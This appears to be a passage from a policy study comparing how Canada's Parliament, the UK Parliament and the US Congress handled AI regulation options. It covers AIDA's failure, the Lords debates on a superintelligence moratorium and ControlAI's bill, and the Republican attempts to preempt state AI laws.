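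### Canada's bill within a bill

Canada's government started earlier than South Korea's current Assembly, introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AIDA was the third part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. According to an analysis from Taiwan's National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University, parts of the later South Korean Act resemble AIDA, including the idea of a high-impact system.

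AIDA would have required companies responsible for high-impact systems to identify and reduce risks, keep records and give the public some information. It would also have let a minister order a company to stop using such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. But the bill did not define "high-impact". The government intended to do that later by regulation, so members of the House of Commons did not know which systems the bill would cover when they approved it in principle in April 2023.

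Critics also objected that the government had held no public consultation before introducing AIDA. Some disliked the bill's enforcement plan because the proposed AI and Data Commissioner would have worked under the minister responsible for promoting the industry.

The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, responded by offering amendments in the fall of 2023, while the Commons industry committee was already hearing witnesses. The committee received the full text only on November 28, in a letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023). The amendments listed kinds of high-impact system, strengthened the commissioner's role and added obligations for general-purpose systems. The EU also added rules for such models after its original proposal, but there legislators wrote them rather than the government.

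The timing made the hearings less useful. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association appeared on November 2, according to the House of Commons industry committee's *Evidence* (2023), 26 days before the committee had the new text. Later witnesses could address the changes. One was Alexandre Shee, an AI company executive who also worked with an international partnership on AI. According to openparliament.ca, which publishes parliamentary debates, Shee wanted Parliament to pass AIDA but thought the amendments ignored the collection and labelling of data.

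In March 2024 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that the committee had heard about the AI part of the bill from large technology companies but not from Canadian businesses, according to CKPGToday's *MPs to move on AI bill without testimony from Canadian companies* (2024). The Chamber had an obvious interest in more business testimony, but its complaint about process resembled the one campaigners had made about the original bill. Both groups were commenting on a text that the government kept changing.

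The committee then began reviewing C-27 clause by clause, but it got stuck on the privacy provisions and never voted on Champagne's AI amendments. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced plans to resign and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and kills the government bills still before Parliament, so AIDA died without a vote on its details. Schattschneider's warning about larger, unrelated conflicts fits this case, since a dispute over privacy and then a crisis in the governing party took up the time AIDA needed.

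### Studies without a bill

The next government appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. Parliamentary committees also took up the subject, and in September 2025 the Commons ethics committee agreed to study AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated" (*Evidence*, 2025).

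This study brought the debate over superintelligence into Parliament. On February 2, 2026, the committee heard from Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the Université de Montréal, according to openparliament.ca. In October 2025, the institute had organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Solomon, the minister, appeared before the committee three days after these supporters of the most stringent option.

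A Commons committee that recommends a ban cannot make the government draft one. According to openparliament.ca, Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois member, complained in the industry committee that when a committee examines AI, "it does a study, it releases a report and things carry on". Ste-Marie was speaking to Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, whose nonprofit, AI Governance and Safety Canada, has made recommendations to the government since 2022. Tessari L'Allié saw only "baby steps", such as the creation of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

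Parliament's work on AI is also spread thinly across committees. Senate committees have studied AI and human rights, its effects on Canadian society, and its use in communications. In December 2026, *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reported interest from several parties in a permanent Commons committee on AI. Such a committee would give MPs a regular place to debate AI and build expertise.

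### Who wrote the options, and who changed them

South Korean legislators sponsored bills containing the different options and combined them in committee. The sponsors may not have written the bills themselves, because South Korean ministries sometimes ask friendly members to introduce bills for them. Still, the combined bill had sponsors in both main camps, so it did not depend on one leader staying in office. Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, noted its bipartisan support "despite political turmoil". Procedure also helped, because impeaching a president does not end the Assembly's work, whereas proroguing Canada's Parliament stops nearly all of its business.

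In Canada, the government wrote both the original policy options in AIDA and the amendments proposed to replace them. Champagne presented the amendments as a response to feedback, so witnesses and committee members may have influenced them, but Parliament made no changes to the bill.

The South Korean committee changed its members' bills, at least by adding the investigation clause. The Assembly then let the ministry decide how large and how risky a model must be before Article 32 applies, the decision that matters most for advanced AI. Neither later amendment returned that decision to the Assembly.

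## The UK Parliament's debates on superintelligence

The British government promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. Parliament debated these models anyway, and some members argued for the strictest options. In January 2026 the House of Lords spent about an hour debating whether governments should agree to stop developing superintelligence.

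Most of these debates took place in the House of Lords, which is not elected. Its members include bishops, former ministers and scientists, and they can raise or support policy options that sound far-fetched without risking their seats. Their speeches are therefore weak evidence of what elected members of the House of Commons (MPs) think.

### Debates that end without a vote

A question for short debate lets a member of the Lords raise a subject that the government has not put before the House. The member asks what the government plans to do about it, others speak for a few minutes each, and a minister answers. The debate usually lasts an hour or an hour and a half. It does not end in a vote, because the House votes only on motions, which are forms of words it can accept or reject.

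MPs can hold similar debates in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber. There a member does move a motion, but one that proposes no action, such as "That this House has considered AI safety". Members cannot call a vote on the topic, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes the official record of debates.

A member can raise a policy option in these debates without a draft bill, a majority or a minister's consent. However, the record doesn't show how many members agree with it. An observer can count only the members who chose to speak, and they probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

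### The moratorium debate of January 29, 2026

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament (2026) lists ten speakers, including Hunt, before Baroness Lloyd of Effra's reply for the government. A government whip also intervened to remind members to keep to four minutes.

Five of the ten supported a moratorium or prohibition: Hunt, the Liberal Democrats Lord Strasburger and Lord Clement-Jones, the Bishop of Hereford, and Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States under President Trump would probably obstruct it. The other four doubted or opposed the idea. They and Neville-Jones suggested several of the alternatives.

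| Option | Who proposed or backed it | Who doubted it | The minister's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| International moratorium or prohibition | Hunt, Strasburger, the Bishop of Hereford, Foster, Clement-Jones | Neville-Jones (for now), Tarassenko, Stevenson, Patel, Markham | Did not mention it |
| Expert commission on the ethics of superintelligence | Tarassenko; Hunt and Clement-Jones praised the model | Nobody | Did not mention it |
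| New domestic regulation | Tarassenko, Stevenson, Patel, Clement-Jones | Markham, unless every country regulates | Would not speculate about legislation |
| Compulsory testing by the AI Security Institute | Tarassenko, as something to consult on | Nobody | Called close collaboration with companies the best way |
| Compulsory company reports and audits | Neville-Jones | Nobody | Did not address it |
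| Licensing of advanced AI | Clement-Jones, listing a campaign's proposals | Nobody | Did not address it |
| Talks through the Commonwealth | Foster | Nobody | Noted that Commonwealth countries belong to a testing network |
| Research on "kill switches", shared with other countries | Markham | Nobody | Did not address it |

The AI Security Institute is the government body that tests advanced models. It relies on voluntary agreements with the companies.

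Members disagreed mainly about whether anyone could enforce a moratorium. Hunt pointed to arms control, noting that rival powers had agreed a nuclear treaty in the 1980s and that the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in the 1990s. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years, but it was not universally ratified until 2009. If Hunt meant the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

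Lord Markham, a Conservative, replied that nuclear weapons need huge, visible facilities, yet North Korea had still built them. Superintelligence would be easier to hide, he argued, so a one-sided moratorium would leave its development to North Korea or al-Qaeda. Hunt had not asked for a one-sided moratorium, although an international one would become one-sided if enough countries ignored it. Markham's claim that superintelligence would be easier to hide is also doubtful. Three weeks earlier, Lord Goldsmith had told the Lords that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chips in massive data centers, which governments could monitor. With four minutes each, members mostly read out their positions, and nobody raised this point in reply to Markham.

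Lloyd said that existing regulators would supervise most AI at the point of use. She described the institute's work, including tests of more than 30 models and a £15 million research program on keeping AI controllable. She also listed investments, such as more than £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies, and promised to keep the House informed of any proposals. Hunt had asked about plans for a moratorium. There were evidently none, but Lloyd did not say why.

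### What was new and what recurred

The same requests and replies came up repeatedly that winter. In the Westminster Hall debate of December 10, 2025, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed called for an AI bill and perhaps a Commons AI committee, according to Westminster Brief. Anneliese Dodds, a former Labour minister, wanted the bill to require advance evaluations of frontier models. Shockat Adam, another independent, wanted a stronger legal remit for the institute and warned that lobbyists would fight a British bill as they had fought SB 1047 in California. Another MP said regulating AI was like regulating the wheel rather than the car.

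One member, apparently Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, said a ban on superintelligence would have to include the United States and China. Most of the debate was about other topics, including chatbots, fraud, sign language and an MP's experiment with an AI copy of himself.

On January 8, 2026, twelve members of the Lords spoke in a short debate that focused much more on loss of control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. The British ban was more specific than the December calls for an AI bill. Goldsmith asked whether data centers should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence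 first. When the minister, Lord Leong, said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, Clement-Jones asked whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

In the same debate, Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested a commission modeled on the committee that the philosopher Mary Warnock led from 1982 to 1984, which considered what scientists should be allowed to do with human embryos. That committee proposed a 14-day limit on research when embryos survived in the laboratory for only about two days. Harding raised the idea again on January 26, during oral questions to ministers (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026), and Hunt and Tarassenko took it up on January 29. Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended this approach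 to AI eight years earlier, which fits Kingdon's account of existing solutions being attached to new problems.

The Warnock model may be too slow for superintelligence. Warnock's committee took two years to report, and Parliament took another six to pass the resulting law. Fairfax thought there might be only five years to act, and Baroness Cass feared there were fewer. If they were right, the same process would take too long unless ministers imposed temporary limits in the meantime.

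On February 3, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence, and called for independent testing before and after release. Tarassenko again asked for an expert commission, this time to study how fast AI was progressing. Viscount Colville asked whether Britain would copy a Californian law under which developers publish assessments of catastrophic risk. He called it the AI Transparency Act, but his description fits SB 53. In reply, Leong talked about investment, skills and small businesses, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He came closest to a commitment when he said the government would "legislate where necessary".

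### ControlAI: a wider debate or a supplied script?

Hunt began his speech by thanking ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, for its support. Foster also thanked the group in that debate. On January 8, Fairfax had said it helped him prepare his speech, and Baroness Ritchie had mentioned its briefings. Members of the Lords often name the groups that help them.

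In January, Clement-Jones said the campaign had more than 100 parliamentary supporters, and by the end of July Fortune (2026) put the figure at more than 125. Fortune reported that Berger was leading the effort through ControlAI, but it is unconfirmed whether she was already working with the group when she asked her question in February.

These supporters had not all endorsed a ban. Fortune described a campaign for the government to recognize superintelligence as a security threat, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote that the group also wanted binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that a September letter from members asking the prime minister to support a bill banning superintelligence gathered just over 70 signatures. The letter may have had less time to attract signatures, but members were probably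 also less willing to endorse a ban than a warning.

Similarities between the speeches are good evidence that ControlAI supplied a script. Fairfax asked the government to acknowledge the extinction risk formally and lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence, and Foster repeated these requests three weeks later. Hunt and Foster both compared a prohibition to the ban on chemical weapons and quoted the head of Google DeepMind on pausing AI development. In different debates, Goldsmith and Clement-Jones quoted the same remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3 percent of how AI systems work.

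Repetition is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of these quotations had been in the news. The ministers Leong and Lloyd also used almost the same sentence about being unable to predict AI's effects over the next five, ten or 20 years, and cited the same number of tested models and the same research fund. Ministers read from briefs that civil servants write, but this doesn't mean the government has no view of its own.

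The case that ControlAI widened the debate rests on the discussion its supporters prompted. Hunt's question gave Tarassenko, Neville-Jones and Markham a reason to propose alternatives, though none of them mentioned the group. Foster, who did mention it, added the Commonwealth to the discussion, citing a declaration on responsible AI from a conference in Kuala Lumpur. Other organisations also supplied members with information. Mohamed had thanked another campaign group, PauseAI, for help with his December speech. The Institution of Engineering and Technology briefed members for the January 8 debate, and the House of Lords Library prepared material describing disagreement among experts about losing control of AI. In a debate that June, Lord McNally said that briefings seemed to come "from two directions", one of them the technology sector, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

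Both readings could be true, since ControlAI may have provided much of what the supporters said and, by getting the subject onto the agenda, allowed others to say something different. To separate its influence from members' own views, a researcher would need its briefings, the dates it met each member, and a record of what those members had said before. If members with no earlier interest in AI began to make the group's requests soon after a meeting, that would be evidence of a script. If they had long held these views, the group's help would look more like Hall and Deardorff's subsidy to allies. Fairfax fits the second case, since he told the Lords that he had first raised such concerns in his twenties and had spoken on the subject again two years before. To judge ControlAI's effect on the wider debate, a researcher would need to find out whether members it had never briefed began to propose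 their own options, and whether they would have done so without Hunt's question.

### The promised bill and the private ones

Labour promised rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government kept putting off the legislation. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness said that the government had described the planned bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's", and that ministers had reportedly delayed the consultation on it. In January 2026, Clement-Jones complained that there was still neither a consultation nor a draft bill. Leong told the Lords that month that he personally thought it would be hard for one bill to cover all of AI.

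Individual members also proposed legislation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in 2023 to create a central AI authority, and was still campaigning for such a law in 2026. In Holmes (2026), *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, he argued that waiting and relying on voluntary measures was holding back the benefits of AI and failing to protect people. His approach covers AI in general, while ControlAI's focuses more on the most capable models.

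Sobel proposed a more drastic measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with attacks on essential services. The amendment would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that the group worked on it with him and that more than ten MPs supported it. Shutting down a data center would halt the AI models running there, but it may also interrupt access to hospital records or a bank's payments.

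On September 8, 2026, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The draft has 42 sections, more than most backbenchers could write without outside help. Hall and Deardorff's theory therefore fits Britain better than expected at the drafting stage, but ControlAI could not provide the government's support. When Sobel introduced the bill, members of the US Congress were preparing their own ban, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

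ControlAI's undated draft of the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* may differ from the text that Sobel introduced. The draft defines superintelligence by the danger a system poses to the state, not by whether it surpasses people at everything. A system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition might exclude a brilliant scientific system with no such ability but include a less general system that was extremely good at hacking.

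The draft would also restrict work that comes well before superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills", each performed with little or no human direction: carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. It would make automated AI research a crime unless a person approved each important stage in advance. California's SB 27 would only slow such research.

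Suppose a London company with a turnover of £20 billion trains a model to break into networks by itself, hoping to find weaknesses before criminals do. Under the draft, deliberately trying to improve that skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defense. A court could fine the company £2 billion, a tenth of its turnover, and add up to about £2.7 million for each day it continued. The court would also have to order the model destroyed, unless investigators needed it as evidence. People responsible could go to prison for life.

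Advanced models can already break into networks, so a ban like this would affect current research in Britain. Supporters might reply that it should, because nobody can safely stop the last step toward superintelligence if every earlier step is legal. But an MP who opposes superintelligence could reasonably object to life sentences for work on today's models. The draft covers an activity only if a substantial part of it takes place in the United Kingdom, so it would affect Google DeepMind's work in London much more than research by developers in California or China. For that reason, it also requires ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

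Sobel acknowledged in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill might not deliver an international agreement by itself, but he thought it would force the government to face the threat. The government refused to support the bill, though Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were exploring narrower action on national security risks.

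### The committee's bill and the prime minister's compact

Six days after Sobel introduced his bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he also chairs, called for a different bill. The committee of six MPs and six peers had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions, according to its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The report was not simply an extension of Sobel's campaign, since the inquiry began in July 2025 and Lord Alton was chairing the committee when the AI minister gave evidence in February 2026.

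The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) describes a law with stricter duties for riskier systems, a single AI regulator, and bans on some uses. The committee objected that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones. It wanted some high-risk systems to need advance approval, a form of licensing. Approval would depend on the risk to human rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, rather than on the model's capabilities. The proposed bans cover uses such as subliminal manipulation but do not cover superintelligence.

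*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations. The government's reply, published on November 20, emphasized the role of existing regulators. This was close to what Leong and Lloyd had told the Lords in January.

By then the government had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who wanted an international deal. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers had trouble agreeing how far rules should go. Lake secured a Commons debate on restricting superintelligence that autumn, but local press reports conflict on its date. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) said it was expected on the evening of October 26, while *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) on November 18 still described it as upcoming.

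Burnham went much further than earlier ministers in describing the danger. On November 30 he told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of Commons committees, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's aims: human control over AI, openness about risks and quick reporting of incidents, checks by independent experts, and beneficial uses.

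Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government has set no timetable for an AI bill, and that Burnham, when asked about one, said international principles should come first. He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might have to act sooner.

The compact is international, as Hunt and Fairfax wanted, but it replaces the ban with milder options, mainly incident reporting and independent evaluation, which should be easier to agree on. Yet Neville-Jones's objection still applies, because Trump will be president until January 2029 and the United States belongs to the G20. If Britain waits for principles, it would also enter the talks without having made these duties law at home. A British law could be a model for other countries, as Harding argued the Warnock rules had been.

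| Option | Voiced | Drafted | Put to a vote | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Yes | Yes, in Sobel's bill | Unconfirmed | No |
| Duty to seek a worldwide ban | Yes | Yes, in Sobel's bill | Unconfirmed | No |
| Power to halt a model | Yes | Yes, in Sobel's amendment | Unconfirmed | No |
| Central AI authority | Yes | Yes, in Holmes's bill | Unconfirmed | No |
| Licensing | Yes | No known text | No | No |
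| Expert commission | Yes | Needs no law | No | Not set up |
| Commonwealth talks | Yes | Needs no law | No | Not adopted |

The shutdown power may have the best chance of a vote, because the government has promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Sobel has urged the Lords to take up his amendment to it.

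## The attempt to bar US states from regulating AI

Republicans in the US Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, first through a budget bill and then through a defense bill. These attempts failed in July and December 2025, and President Trump then tried to discourage state laws by executive order. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a shorter, narrower freeze on state laws and, in exchange, federal duties for AI developers.

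### Where the idea came from

Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that promotes free markets and limited government. In *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, which the institute published on May 29, 2024, he urged Congress to adopt a "learning period" with few new AI rules. Congress would block new licensing schemes, any new general-purpose AI regulator and open-ended liability for algorithms, and would override state laws that interfered with a national market. The moratorium would cover both federal and state rules, but states would keep some authority over areas such as education, insurance and law enforcement. Thierer (2024) presented the proposal to Congress's Joint Economic Committee on June 4.

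AI companies asked for something similar in early 2025, when the White House invited ideas for an AI action plan. Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI on March 13, proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Companies that joined would be exempt from state laws on the security of frontier models, such as California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. In a footnote, Lehane acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress. Google asked the administration to preempt state rules on frontier AI development, and Meta complained in April that state rules would raise its costs, according to Insurance Journal's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025).

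On April 3, Thierer (2025) proposed the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He wanted Congress to preempt state laws outright, or pass a moratorium if members could not agree on national rules. At a minimum, he wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier models. The submission quoted the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, warning against regulating as Europe and California do. Thierer was therefore offering a finished proposal to a chairman who already shared his aims, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

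On May 8, Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, ended a three-hour hearing by asking four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" for the states or some other form of preemption. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* that Sam Altman of OpenAI wasn't sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of a single, light federal approach. Three days later, Guthrie published the text of a ten-year moratorium.

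Cruz probably got the idea from Thierer, directly or indirectly, since both used the same unusual phrase and the same precedent, a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes. Altman's puzzlement suggests that the phrase did not come from OpenAI. The House text is harder to trace. Guthrie told Privacy Daily that it came from Jay Obernolte and other members of the House AI task force (*House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition*, 2025), but the task force's report had recommended only a study of preemption.

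The House text was also broader than what Thierer and OpenAI had first proposed. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Lichfield, 2025) pointed out that most state AI laws restrict how people use AI, not how companies develop it. Alabama and New Hampshire, for example, ban AI-generated deepfakes in political campaigns. The House text would have suspended nearly all such laws, whereas Lichfield read Thierer's original plan as a limit on rules for developers. By April 2025, however, Thierer also wanted Congress to consider blocking state laws against algorithmic discrimination.

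### Eleven days in the House

Guthrie's text would have barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" for ten years. It appeared late on Sunday, May 11, 2025, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The committee began its markup at 2 p.m. that Tuesday, too soon for a hearing on the text. The session lasted 26 hours and also covered energy, the environment and health care. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, moved to delete the moratorium and lost 24 to 29. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) lists three amendments to the communications part of the bill, which contained the moratorium, and 22 to the health part.

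Before that vote, the idea had come up only in passing at hearings. Cruz had asked his question, and Thierer had included a moratorium or preemption in an eight-part agenda at a House science hearing in April, according to the R Street Institute. A House subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation on May 21, a week after the committee had approved the moratorium and a day before the full House voted. Three of the four witnesses, including Thierer, preferred national rules to state ones. The fourth, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, opposed the moratorium. According to Hendrix's transcript, Pallone missed the hearing because he was fighting the budget bill in the Rules Committee.

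The House passed the bill on May 22 by a single vote. Members had about eight hours overnight to read the final 1,037-page version, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). On June 3 Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she "did not know about this section" and would have voted no if she had, which could have defeated the bill.

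Greene was the only member the newspaper named as having overlooked the AI clause. It also quoted Mike Flood, a Nebraska Republican, but the clause he had missed was about contempt of court. Guthrie had published the AI clause 11 days before the vote, and Democrats had attacked it in the debate, but a member who relied on party leaders to explain such a large bill could easily have missed it.

### How budget rules changed the text

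Republicans used a budget bill to avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement, because they held 53 seats and would have needed at least seven Democrats to meet it. Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass a bill on spending and taxes by a simple majority. But the Byrd rule lets senators challenge any provision of a reconciliation bill that does not affect the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to another purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions break the rule.

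A ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises money, but such a provision can survive the Byrd rule if it is a necessary condition of some item of spending. The House had attached the ban to $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems with AI. Obernolte argued that the moratorium would "safeguard" this money, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), apparently because state laws would hold back the companies that would sell the department its systems. LawAI, a legal research group, replied that it "strains credulity" to call a decade of preemption a necessary condition of a computer upgrade.

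Cruz's committee therefore published a different version on June 5, as Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* noted. It attached the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending internet access, to which the bill would add $500 million. States would have to comply with the moratorium to receive funding. The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, accepted the clause because it now set terms for federal spending, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that the approved text also called the moratorium a "temporary pause".

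Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would lose by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million. Divided equally, that would be $10 million per state, which many states might have given up. An equal share of the original fund would be about $850 million, which hardly any state could afford to refuse. In a LawAI memo, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that a court would most likely read the text as covering the whole fund. MacDonough reopened her review and accepted the clause only if it applied to the new money alone, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

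The budget rules had changed a nationwide ban into a condition that states could in principle refuse. This probably made the measure less useful to AI companies, because California, the state they worried about most, could have turned down $10 million and kept its laws.

### The 99–1 vote

The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it. Cruz defended his text in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which stressed that states could still enforce privacy and child-safety laws that did not single out AI.

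Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut it from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Blackburn then backed out, saying that the new wording could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed its own on children's online safety and privacy (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*).

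Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. It passed 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz urged senators to remove the moratorium after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. He told reporters that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her support and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, according to Sentinel Colorado.

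Cruz's claim is plausible. Even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the clause, they needed four Republicans for a majority. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had publicly criticized the moratorium, and Susan Collins joined the amendment to remove it. Without Blackburn, the amendment might have failed on a tie. But other Republicans may also have been wavering, since the governors had given them good reason to.

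### A hearing, a defense bill and an executive order

On September 18, 2025, a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing called "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" California's legislature had given final approval to SB 53 five days earlier. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the subcommittee, argued that a patchwork of state rules would make the United States lose its lead over China. He said this might be the last in a long series of AI hearings before members marked up bills.

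Three of the four witnesses argued for preemption, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025): Thierer, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center, a think tank. Thierer now offered several options, from a general moratorium to preempting only certain kinds of law, such as rules for frontier models. The fourth witness, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, submitted written testimony with two colleagues (Richards, Hartzog and Durrie, 2025). StateScoop's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’* described the evidence as mixed.

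Hank Johnson of Georgia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, raised a less-discussed risk that a broad preemption law might stop a family from suing a chatbot company for negligence, even in a state with no AI statute, unless Congress wrote an exception. Courts often read a federal law that displaces state "requirements" as also displacing common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025) shows that Johnson also put the Republican governors' June letter on the record.

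That autumn, House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, with Trump's public support. The Byrd rule does not apply to a defense bill, so they could have written a direct ban. But the bill still needed 60 votes, which gave Democrats a say, and some Republicans were still opposed. The leaders gave up in early December and promised to look for another bill to carry preemption.

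Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband money, from states with those laws, reviving part of Cruz's plan without a vote in Congress. Democrats called this executive overreach, according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides*.

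An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the administration did not claim it could. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House subcommittee that Congress would have to act because preemption was "not something that could be done unilaterally". Obernolte, who chaired the subcommittee, described a "federal lane" and a "state lane" for AI rules and wanted the federal government to set national standards first. At another hearing, Pallone objected that the Federal Communications Commission had no power to preempt state AI laws either, although its chairman had suggested it did. The order could still have an effect if states dropped AI bills to keep their grants.

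### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them in releasing it for comment, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

For three years, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). It would therefore leave deepfake bans in place. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In exchange, federal law would require large developers to publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors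 and report incidents, and state attorneys general could help enforce these requirements.

| Version | Length | State laws affected | Federal safety duties in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | 10 years | Most AI laws | None | Passed the House |
| Senate budget bill, June 2025 | 10 years | Most AI laws, in states that took broadband money | None | Removed, 99–1 |
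| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | 5 years | The same, with more exemptions | None | Withdrawn |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | 3 years | Laws on developing AI models | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Published for comment |

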